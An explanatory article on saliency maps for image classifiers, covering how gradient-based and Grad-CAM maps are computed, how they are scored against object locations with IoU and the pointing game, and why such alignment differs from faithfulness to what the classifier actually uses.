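# Whether saliency maps of image classifiers match what people see as the object

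## What saliency maps are and what it means for one to match the object

A saliency map is an array of scores, the same size as an image, that records how much each pixel mattered to an image classifier's output. When the map is shown as a heatmap, the pixels with the highest scores are brightest. Researchers also call it an attribution map or a sensitivity map. They compute these maps because most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which have millions of learned numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a photograph received one label rather than another.

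A saliency map is meant to describe the classifier, but the obvious way to check one is to compare it with the photograph. If the label is "boat", the check is whether the bright pixels lie on the boat. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed gradient maps for a deep image classifier and expected the pixels with the most effect on its score to show where the object is. However, a map can be right or wrong about the classifier whether or not it matches the object.

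### From a class score to a map

A colour photograph of a sailing boat, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The full list of these values is $x$. From $x$ the classifier computes a class score, $S_c(x)$, for every class $c$ it has learned, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The score can be read as the amount of evidence for or against the class, as Samek, Montavon and colleagues explain in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2021). Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, in a step called softmax. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores because the probability of "boat" can rise when only the score for "car" has dropped.

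The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value:

$$\text{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how much the score for "boat" would change if pixel value $i$ changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues motivate this measure with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ gives the importance of pixel value $i$. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but its score is roughly a weighted sum close to any one image, and the gradient gives the weights. To get a single number per pixel, they drop the sign and keep the largest of the three colour values. Dropping the sign is reasonable for photographs because, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017), a dark ball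 on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one.

Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the image itself, value by value:

$$\text{Input × Gradient}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by pixel value $i$ estimates how much of the class score would disappear if someone set that pixel to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product this way in *Not Just A Black Box*. The estimate is first-order, meaning it assumes that the score changes linearly between the actual image and zero. A pixel gets a high value in the map only if its own value is away from zero and the class score is sensitive to it. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if zero is the code for black, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the map, however much the classifier relies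 on the ball.

SmoothGrad leaves out the multiplication and averages instead:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad is the average of the input gradients of $n$ copies of the photograph, each with its own random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because raw gradients tend to look speckled, and averaging over near-identical images cancels the fluctuations between them. They saw little change beyond 50 copies, and generally preferred how the maps looked when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values.

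Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also adds up many gradients, but along a line. The line starts at a baseline $x'$, a reference image that is often plain black, and ends at the photograph:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients assigns each pixel value its share of the rise in the class score $S_c$ as the photograph $x$ fades in from the baseline $x'$. In practice, one computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and sums the results. The shares add up exactly to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

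Their one-pixel example shows why Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from the baseline instead of using only the gradient at the input. Let the output be $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Input × Gradient is also zero, even though removing the pixel would drop the output from 1 to 0. Along the line from the baseline 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full output. Researchers call this flattening saturation. A network that is already certain an image shows a boat may hardly respond to small changes in the boat's pixels.

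Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the inside of the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and the last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, whose cells respond to patterns such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{pq}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

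where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. It adds the grids together, each weighted by how strongly the class score responds to it, and keeps the places where the total is positive. For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the grid is 14 by 14. Stretched over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16, so a thin mast gets no outline of its own.

The five maps of one photograph will usually differ, and the weighted-sum classifier shows that this can happen even when every map is computed correctly. For that classifier, the input gradient and SmoothGrad both give $w_i$, at least on average over the noise, which measures sensitivity, while Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients from a black baseline both give $w_ix_i$, which measures contribution. Maps of real networks can disagree even more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution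 in Explainable AI*, explain that a map has to divide the classifier's single output number among all the pixels, and that infinitely many divisions are possible without further conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions.

### Four senses of perceptual alignment

Perceptual alignment means that a saliency map matches what people see as the object or the parts that identify it. Researchers have meant at least four things by the term.

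In the simplest sense, a saliency map matches the object when its bright pixels lie on the object. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) defines alignment as the intersection of the map with the true region of interest. One of its scores is the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside an outline such as a human expert might draw.

A map may also resemble the object, so that someone who saw only the map could make out a hull and a sail. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) calls a map "structured" in roughly this sense, as opposed to a scatter of unrelated positive and negative spots.

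A saliency map can also be judged by how well it matches the parts of an object that people use to recognise it. A human importance map records the regions that people mark, look at or need when they recognise an object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) takes its human importance maps from ClickMe, a collection that covers part of ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs on which many classifiers are trained. If people recognise a boat mainly by its sail, a saliency map spread evenly over the boat would match the boat's location well but the human importance map less well.

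Lastly, researchers can ask people to judge the maps. Bordt and colleagues showed participants two maps of the same picture and asked which better highlighted the object. Participants' answers may reflect all the other considerations, as well as a preference for crisp pictures.

A saliency map can match an object in location but not in appearance, or the reverse, as a photograph of a cat and a dog in the paper by Selvaraju and colleagues shows. The Grad-CAM map for the class "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, but it is a soft blob whose shape doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other cat. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produces a map full of fine, recognisable detail. But its map for "tiger cat" looks almost the same as its map for "boxer", the dog's class, so it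 doesn't single out the cat. Which of the two methods is better aligned with the object therefore depends on whether alignment means location or resemblance.

### Faithfulness

All four senses compare a map with people or with the object. Faithfulness is instead how accurately a map shows what the classifier's output depends on, regardless of what people think of the map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a paper on mammography, describes it as whether a map marks the pixels the classifier uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that a faithful explanation identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

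In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or whether it is true of the model, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. They argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was true of it would not need the explanation. They also object to using human-provided right answers, because these reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do, whereas an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. By the same reasoning, the outline of the boat can't be used to test whether a saliency map is faithful.

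The boat example comes from a real case, the winning method in the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) report that the method often did not detect the object at all. It recognised boats by the presence of water, trains by rails, and horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. It scored well because the test pictures had the same regularities. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the dependence on water held for almost all the samples in the dataset.

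For that classifier, a faithful map of the sailing boat is bright on the lake and dark on the boat. It is a poor match in all four senses: it misses the object, shows no hull or sail, leaves out the parts people use to recognize a boat, and would presumably get low ratings from people. A map that lit up the boat would match in all four senses, but it would mislead anyone who trusted it. They would expect the classifier to recognize a boat on a trailer, where Samek and Müller expect a classifier of this kind to fail.

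An observer seldom knows beforehand what the classifier depends on. If the map highlights the lake, the classifier may be using the water, or the method may have put the scores in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a fault in the classifier from a fault in the map, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. They also note that context can contribute to a prediction, and in their example of a butterfly on a leaf, some of the highlighted pixels are on the leaf. Likewise, a map that highlights the boat is good news if the classifier really uses the boat, but the map alone cannot show whether it does.

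*ExSum* (2022) points out that when maps are scored by their agreement with people, a correct explanation ought to score low for some models. It also argues that a reader may reasonably prefer whichever of two equally correct explanations is closer to what people expect, because it is easier to understand. That seems right, but it makes agreement with people a tie-breaker between maps whose faithfulness is already known by other means.

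Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A map replaces a complicated function with one number per pixel, so it must lose some information. Jacovi and Goldberg think that strict faithfulness will likely never be achieved, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Faithfulness also depends on the question the map is meant to answer. In the one-pixel example, a gradient of zero is correct about the effect of a tiny change to the pixel but badly wrong about the effect of removing it. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what the maps are for, and distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?", which can require different maps for the same image of a dog.

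### The data manifold

Whether a map looks meaningful to people depends partly on the geometry of realistic images. A handwritten 3 on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 grey values, so it can be treated as a single point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Nearly every other point in that space looks like static. Thickening the stroke of the 3 slightly changes many of the values, but the picture is still a digit that somebody could have written. If the same total amount of change is instead spread over the image as faint grey dots, the result is something no pen would produce, even if a person can still read the 3.

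The data manifold is the thin, curved, low-dimensional set of realistic images within the space of all pixel arrays. It is low-dimensional because a few independent adjustments, such as stroke thickness, slant and the size of the curves, account for most of the difference between one digit and the next. Each image on the manifold has a tangent space, which consists of the directions in which that image can change slightly and stay realistic. Similarly, the Earth's surface is a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, and for a person standing on it, north and east are tangent directions while straight up is not. Thickening a digit's stroke moves the image along the manifold. Scattering dots across the image moves it in a direction that points almost entirely away from the manifold, and researchers call such directions, and the images they lead to, off-manifold.

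An input gradient has one number for every pixel value, so it too is a direction in this space. Adding a little of it to the 3 moves the image in that direction. Any such map can therefore be split into a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it. Bordt and colleagues argue that people would struggle to find meaning in the part at right angles, because it describes changes that don't lead to a realistic picture.

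Nobody has a formula for the set of all realistic digits, so researchers estimate it with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image to a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The images that the decoder can produce approximate the manifold, and the image changes produced by slightly adjusting each number span the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues use ten numbers for digits of 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves 1,014 dimensions at right angles to the tangent space. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same idea to colour pictures of faces, with 256 numbers representing 12,288 pixel values. The estimate depends on the quality of the autoencoder, because a realistic detail that the decoder cannot reproduce will count as off-manifold.

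A direction in the tangent space may also have nothing to do with the label. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the tangent part of a map will always have structure but will not always explain the decision. For example, a map that amounted to "thicken the stroke" would look very much like a 3, but it would not help explain why the classifier labeled the digit a 3 rather than an 8.

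## Whether the maps fall on the object: digits, clothing, faces and photographs

Location is the easiest sense of perceptual alignment to measure. Researchers need only a saliency map, an outline or box around the object, and a rule for comparing the two. Most studies use intersection-over-union or the pointing game, but both can score a good map too low or a poor map too high.

### Two scores on a small grid

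Imagine an image of 25 pixels in which the object covers the six pixels in bold. A saliency method has produced these values:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.0 & 0.2 & 0.0 & 0.1\\ 0.0 & \mathbf{0.6} & \mathbf{0.9} & \mathbf{0.3} & 0.0\\ 0.1 & \mathbf{0.7} & \mathbf{0.8} & \mathbf{0.2} & 0.1\\ 0.0 & 0.1 & 0.0 & 0.1 & 0.6\\ 0.2 & 0.0 & 0.1 & 0.0 & 0.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Intersection-over-union (IoU) compares two regions, so the researcher first has to turn the map into a region, by choosing a threshold and keeping only the pixels above it. If $A$ is the object and $B$ is the set of pixels kept, then

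$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 0 when the two regions do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. A threshold of 0.5 keeps five pixels here, four of them on the object. The object and the selection together cover seven pixels, so the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57.

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest value. In the grid, that pixel has a value of 0.9 and lies on the object, so the map scores a hit. The pointing score is the share of images in a set with a hit.

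The weakness of IoU is that it depends on the threshold. In the example, raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves two pixels and an IoU of 0.33, and lowering it to 0.25 gives an IoU of 0.71, although the map has not changed. Researchers have no standard threshold. *REVEX* (2024), which deals with video, tries thresholds in steps of 0.05 and keeps the one that gives the highest IoU. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) keeps the top 30 per cent of pixels in every map. Under that rule, even a perfect map of an object that fills a tenth of the image cannot score above 0.33, because the selection is three times as large as the object. The same paper warns of the opposite error, in which a map gets a high IoU by covering one large target while missing several small ones that also matter.

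IoU also drops when a map marks only part of the object. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports ImageNet results for a map based on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the pixels. On average, 91 per cent of the pixels above the threshold were on the object, but they covered only 22 per cent of it, and the IoU was 0.20. A reader who saw only the IoU could wrongly conclude that the map had missed the object. *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) left gradient maps out of its IoU comparison because they highlight only the edges of the object.

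The pointing game has no threshold, but its result depends only on the pixel with the highest value. If the stray 0.6 near the right edge of the grid rose to 1.0, the hit would become a miss, while the IoU at a threshold of 0.5 would stay at 0.57. A map with a single bright pixel on the object and nothing else scores a hit, though its IoU is only 1/6. When several pixels tie for the highest value, the result depends on which one the program picks. A variant called the energy pointing game, which *DAVE* (2026) uses, measures the share of the map's total that falls inside the object's box, so it doesn't rely on one pixel. If it used the object's outline instead of a box, the grid would score 3.5 out of 5.2, or 0.67.

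These numbers mean little without a chance rate. A map that puts its top pixel at random will hit the object in 6 out of 25 cases, or 0.24, which is the object's share of the image. A uniform map also has an energy score of 0.24. A map that is bright everywhere has an IoU of 0.24 too, because it selects the whole image, and random selections of fewer pixels do worse on average. If the object fills 60 per cent of a photograph, a score of 0.6 may therefore be no better than chance. Even the object's share is a lenient standard for photographs, because people tend to put the subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre of every map would beat it.

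### Digits with a decoy

MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, white on black, at 28 by 28 pixels. On its own, it is a weak test of whether maps fall on the object. As Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the entire digit helps to predict the label and the background is zero, so the image has no irrelevant part for a map to avoid. Input × Gradient would be zero on this background for any model, because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

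In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added an irrelevant coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every image and trained a small convolutional network on each of two versions of the data. In one version the colour matched the digit, with red for every 0, orange for every 1 and so on. In the other the colours were random, so only the digit could predict the label. They then computed input gradients, kept the pixels more than one standard deviation above the mean, and averaged the IoU and the pointing score over the test images. They call such an average explanation alignment.

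| Colours in training | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | IoU with digit | Pointing at digit | IoU with square | Pointing at square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.294 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Matching | 0.996 | 0.461 | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.222 | 0.937 |

The scores for the digit come from test images with matching colours, and those for the square from test images with random colours.

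This experiment is valuable because its accuracy figures show, without any map, what the network relied on. The network trained on matching colours lost more than half its accuracy when the colours became random, so it was relying on the square. Its low scores on the digit are therefore correct, as low scores on the boat would be for the classifier that recognised boats by water.

Bang and colleagues do not give chance rates, but they can be roughly estimated from pixel counts. The square covers 25 of 784 pixels, or 3 per cent, so a pointing score of 0.937 is about thirty times the chance rate. For a digit drawn with 100 pixels, the chance rate would be 0.13. The network that uses the digit scores far above that, and the network that uses the square scores well below it.

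The IoU values look worse than they are. If the digit and the area selected from the map each had 100 pixels, an IoU of 0.294 would mean that they shared about 45. For the square, an IoU of 0.222 could mean that the selected area covered the whole square and nearly 90 other pixels. The IoU for a small target will be low unless the threshold happens to select about as many pixels as the target contains.

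Even for the network that used the digit, the top pixel fell outside the digit in 30 per cent of images. These misses must lie on the black background, because that network's top pixel never fell on the square. Some may be relevant to the classification, since a few white pixels on the left of a 3 would turn it into an 8, and the input gradient measures the effect of small changes to black pixels as well as white ones. The outline of the digit leaves out such gaps, although a person might also point to them when explaining why the figure is a 3. Other misses may be noise, and neither score separates them from the relevant ones.

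### BlockMNIST

The coloured square always sits in a corner where no digit appears, but *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses a decoy placed in positions where digits also appear. Each image in its BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines unrelated to the label. Shah and colleagues wanted to imitate photographs, where the object can be in different places and the rest of the picture contains edges much like the object's.

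The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on test images. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero left almost all of their predictions unchanged, so they did not depend on it. A map of what the predictions depend on should therefore mark only the digit's block, while a random map would put half of its scores in each block.

With ordinary training, the input gradients of a ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) and a plain fully connected network highlighted both blocks. The gradients of adversarially robust networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to fool them, highlighted the digit and left the null block dark, apparently because such training makes networks less sensitive to uninformative changes. The pattern held for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten digits.

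Shah and colleagues' explanation is feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the features that distinguish the classes appear in other images. To test this, they built BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. With this change alone, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The coloured-square experiment fits the same explanation, because no digit ever appears in the corner and the gradients of the network that uses the digit do not mark the corner.

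Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each image is a row of $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal for the label, and the others contain only weak noise. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer and unlimited width. An earlier result shows that if training such a network converges, it produces a classifier that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. They prove that one such classifier has a gradient of the same size on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the rest. With ten blocks, its saliency map is equally bright on five, but only one of those holds the signal. They confirmed this with a network of 10,000 hidden units, which classified every test image correctly.

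Averaging or accumulating gradients did not fix the problem. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation all highlighted the null block in ordinary networks. Occlusion did too, even though it doesn't use gradients. It covers one patch of the image at a time and records the effect on the output.

The leaked scores are wrong as a list of the pixels the prediction depends on, since erasing the null block changes almost nothing. They may still be right as a measure of where small changes would affect the class score, because these networks have learned from other images that a digit could be there. A person who reads the map as a picture of "what the network looked at" will be misled in either case.

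### Clothing

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but contains small grey pictures of garments, shoes and bags instead of digits. Shah and colleagues used it to test how informative the highlighted pixels were, but did not measure how much those pixels overlapped with the garment.

They ranked the pixels of each picture by the size of the gradient, kept, say, the top 10 per cent and set the rest to zero. They trained a new network on the reduced pictures and recorded its accuracy, then repeated this with the bottom 10 per cent and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. If large gradients mark the pixels that matter, the difference should be positive. For ordinary fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, it was generally no better than for a random ranking, but for robust networks it was clearly larger.

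On photographs, the difference was negative when they kept less than about 40 per cent of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for predicting the label than those with the smallest. This happened with ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The test is limited because it measures the accuracy of a new network, which can use clues that the original never used. Shah and colleagues say that the test can't be conclusive without knowing what the original network had learned, which is why they built BlockMNIST.

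None of this shows whether the maps fall on the shirt. Someone could measure that as Bang and colleagues did for digits, by treating every pixel brighter than the black background as part of the garment. But the chance rate would be much higher, because a coat fills a large part of its frame and even a pixel chosen at random would often land on it.

### Faces

For faces, Bang and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "blond hair". They trained two ResNet-50 networks to recognise a smile. The training images for one network showed smiling and unsmiling people in equal proportions for black and blond hair. Those for the other had a bias of 100 to 1 towards black-haired people smiling. On a test set with a milder bias of the same kind, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 0.918 and 0.936.

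The biased network had learned hair colour. Its accuracy was above 0.99 for the combinations of hair colour and smile that were common in training, but 0.15 and 0.47 for the two rare ones. The maps, made with Grad-CAM and a threshold of 0.5, are consistent with this. With the mouth as the target region, the biased network's maps had an IoU of 0.005 and a pointing score of 0.000, compared with 0.175 and 0.263 for the unbiased network. In the examples that Bang and colleagues show, the biased network's maps often cover hair and eyebrows.

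A pointing score of 0.263 is low, but the mouth is a small region and not the only evidence of a smile. The unbiased network's maps also covered the cheeks and eyes, from which people can also recognize a smile. Bang and colleagues therefore trained three more networks on the unbiased data, all in the same way, and compared the maps with several regions of the face.

| Network | Accuracy | Pointing at mouth | Pointing at nose | Pointing at skin | IoU with skin |
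|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.840 | 0.020 | 0.994 | 0.131 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.543 | 1.000 | 0.236 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.390 | 0.298 | 0.999 | 0.201 |

The three networks are almost equally accurate, but their maps centre on different parts of the face. Grad-CAM's coarse cells can blur the mouth and nose together, so a small difference between networks would mean little, but the difference here is large (0.840 against 0.002). The near-perfect pointing scores for skin are almost uninformative. Bang and colleagues attribute them to the size of the skin region, which covers most of the face and contains the smaller regions.

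### Photographs

In the largest comparison in *Explanation Alignment*, Bang and colleagues measured how well the saliency maps of 195 networks trained on ImageNet overlap with the dataset's bounding boxes. The networks date from the 2010s and early 2020s and range from VGG-16 to the Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could compute for 150 of the networks. A network's score therefore depends heavily on the saliency method, so a comparison between networks has to use the same one.

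Vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and exchange information between them, scored lower than convolutional networks when input gradients were used to make the maps. Their gradients tend to highlight whole rectangles, so the gap may be due more to the shape of the maps than to any difference in what the networks use.

A network's accuracy was only loosely related to how well its maps located the object. ConvNeXt Tiny and RegNetY both label 81 or 82 per cent of images correctly, but their average IoU was 0.35 and 0.57 respectively. A small MobileNet with an accuracy of 63 per cent had a pointing score of 0.78, while ResNeSt-269e, with an accuracy of 85 per cent, scored only 0.45. Bang and colleagues suspect that the MobileNet benefits from ImageNet's large boxes, since its maps are less focused than ResNeSt-269e's. Even a random point would often land in a large box,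 so the ranking is hard to interpret without the chance rate. Bang and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a network's maps located objects and how easily it adapted to a new dataset after seeing one example per class.

For ranking networks, IoU and pointing gave similar answers, with a rank correlation of 0.902, where 1 would mean identical order. They agree much less about saliency methods. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled eight datasets with annotated regions, ranging from X-rays of luggage to pets. One asks whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, and another uses 4,318 photographs of 20 kinds of object from the PASCAL VOC collection, with the object's exact outline as the target. These are their results for a ResNet-18:

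| Method | Man or woman: IoU | Man or woman: pointing | Objects: IoU | Objects: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.496 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.142 | 0.291 | 0.508 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.214 | 0.515 | 0.330 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.340 | 0.291 | 0.527 | 0.241 |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.262 | 0.535 | 0.250 |
| RISE | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.543 | 0.255 |

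Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score. For the photographs of men and women, Integrated Gradients has the highest IoU of the six methods but the lowest pointing score.

The numbers for objects are odd. When the IoU is a half, at least half of the selected pixels must be on the object. The brightest pixel is one of those selected, so one would expect it to be on the object at least half the time, but it is in only 22 to 33 per cent of images. This can happen if the brightest pixels are unusually misplaced, for instance at the border of the image. Still, the discrepancy is a reason for caution. Another is that the paper's discussion praises Grad-CAM on the two medical datasets, although it has the lowest IoU there in the table. The safer conclusion from *Saliency-Bench* is that the choice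 of score can reverse the order of the methods.

Zhang and colleagues also measured faithfulness with an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of their saliency and tracks the probability of the class. For the photographs of men and women, Integrated Gradients and RISE had almost the same IoU, but Integrated Gradients scored 0.363 on insertion and RISE scored 0.845. The test may favour RISE, which builds its maps from partly hidden images. Even so, two methods can have similar IoU and differ greatly on a measure that is supposed to reflect the network.

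More recent work has replaced boxes with outlines. A box around a bicycle also contains a lot of street, and a box around a close-up of a dog may cover most of the photograph. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including several recent kinds of transformer. They used ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the objects. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored best in the pointing game with boxes on convolutional networks and most transformers. But when Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map fell inside the outlines, they found that most of that advantage came from saturation of the box score, meaning that the boxes were too easy to hit for the score to show how accurate a map was.

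They also found that rankings from convolutional networks do not carry over reliably to transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which exchanges information between patches using less computation than standard attention. Attention rollout, a method made for transformers that traces this exchange from layer to layer, gave stable but poorly located maps. Much of the older evidence on where saliency maps fall comes from convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet, so it may not hold for the networks now in use.

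### What a low score can mean

The threshold is the easiest explanation to check, since recomputing the IoU at several thresholds needs no new maps. Precision and recall also help. If nearly all the selected pixels are on the object but cover little of it, as with the relevance propagation map on ImageNet, the map is in the right place and the low IoU comes from the threshold or the shape of the map.

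The map may also be noisy or unsuitable, which a researcher can test by keeping the network fixed and changing the method. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) does this with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The paper's version of relevance propagation uses a special rule for the attention layers, and replacing that rule with plain gradients lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. The transformer was the same in both cases, so the drop came entirely from the map.

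A low score may also correctly show that the classifier uses something other than the object. To confirm this, researchers need to change the images, for example by giving the squares random colours or testing on blond people who smile. A high score does not rule it out either. Bang and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises apples only by their redness. Its map would lie on the apple, but the network could fail on a green one. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train networks to keep their evidence inside marked regions. They treat these regions as weak and possibly incomplete guidance, and say that overlap does not establish that a network relies on what the map marks.

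The region that maps are scored against may also be too narrow. In the smile experiment, network B has a pointing score of 0.002 against the mouth alone, almost the same as the biased network's 0.000. But B had learned from balanced data and its maps centre on the nose, whereas the biased network had learned to rely on hair colour. The bias showed in that network's accuracy, which was 0.15 on one of the rare combinations of hair and smile.

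## Maps that resemble the object whatever the classifier has learned

Some saliency maps show perceptual alignment, either falling on the object or looking like it, because of how the method works. They would look much the same for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. Such a map can score well and convince a viewer while containing little information about the classifier.

### Multiplication by the image

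Imagine an image of only three pixels, with the values 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The first pixel belongs to the background and the other two to the stroke of a digit. Suppose the input gradient is (9, 1, 2). It peaks on the background pixel, because a small change there would move the class score 4.5 times as much as the same change to the white pixel. Input × Gradient gives

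$$(0 \times 9,\ \ 0.5 \times 1,\ \ 1 \times 2) = (0,\ 0.5,\ 2)$$

and peaks on the stroke. The background pixel would get zero even if its gradient were 9,000.

Integrated Gradients has the same property when the baseline is black. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in its formula is then zero for a black pixel, so the gradients along the path have no effect on that pixel's attribution.

Input × Gradient maps of digits and clothing on a black background therefore score well whatever the network has learned. Every pixel outside the object gets zero, so unless the map is blank, its brightest pixel and its entire total must lie on the object. An untrained network would get the same perfect scores. In the digit experiment by Bang and colleagues, Input × Gradient would have eliminated the input gradient's misses on the black background without any change to the network.

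Both methods correctly give black pixels a score of zero, because they estimate how much each pixel contributes compared with black. The map's dark background is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores the background.

Three controls reveal the effect, and the easiest is to change the baseline. If the classifier is a weighted sum with weights (9, 1, 2), Integrated Gradients from a white baseline gives (−9, −0.5, 0). The white pixel no longer appears in the map, and the background has the largest attribution in magnitude.

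A researcher can also invert the images, so that the digits are black on white, and adjust the classifier so that it gives each inverted image the same score as the original. The three pixels become (1, 0.5, 0) and the gradient becomes (−9, −1, −2). Each pixel's gradient is the same size as before, but Input × Gradient is now (−9, −0.5, 0). The Input × Gradient map has moved from the stroke to the background, even though the classifier makes the same decisions.

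The last control is to score the image as if it were a saliency map. The values (0, 0.5, 1) come from no classifier, but on MNIST they would score a hit in the pointing game every time. If a method scores no higher than the image does, its location score has not been shown to reflect the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a related experiment on ImageNet photographs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They multiplied each photograph by two unrelated random vectors in place of gradients and compared the two products. The photograph dominated both, even when the vectors were very different.

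### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that apply to any saliency method. The parameter-randomisation test compares an image's map for the trained network with its map after random numbers replace the learned weights. If the two maps are alike, the method is insensitive to what the network learned. The label-randomisation test compares maps for the trained network with maps for a second network, trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network can memorise its training set but does no better than guessing on new images. A method that produces similar maps for both networks cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

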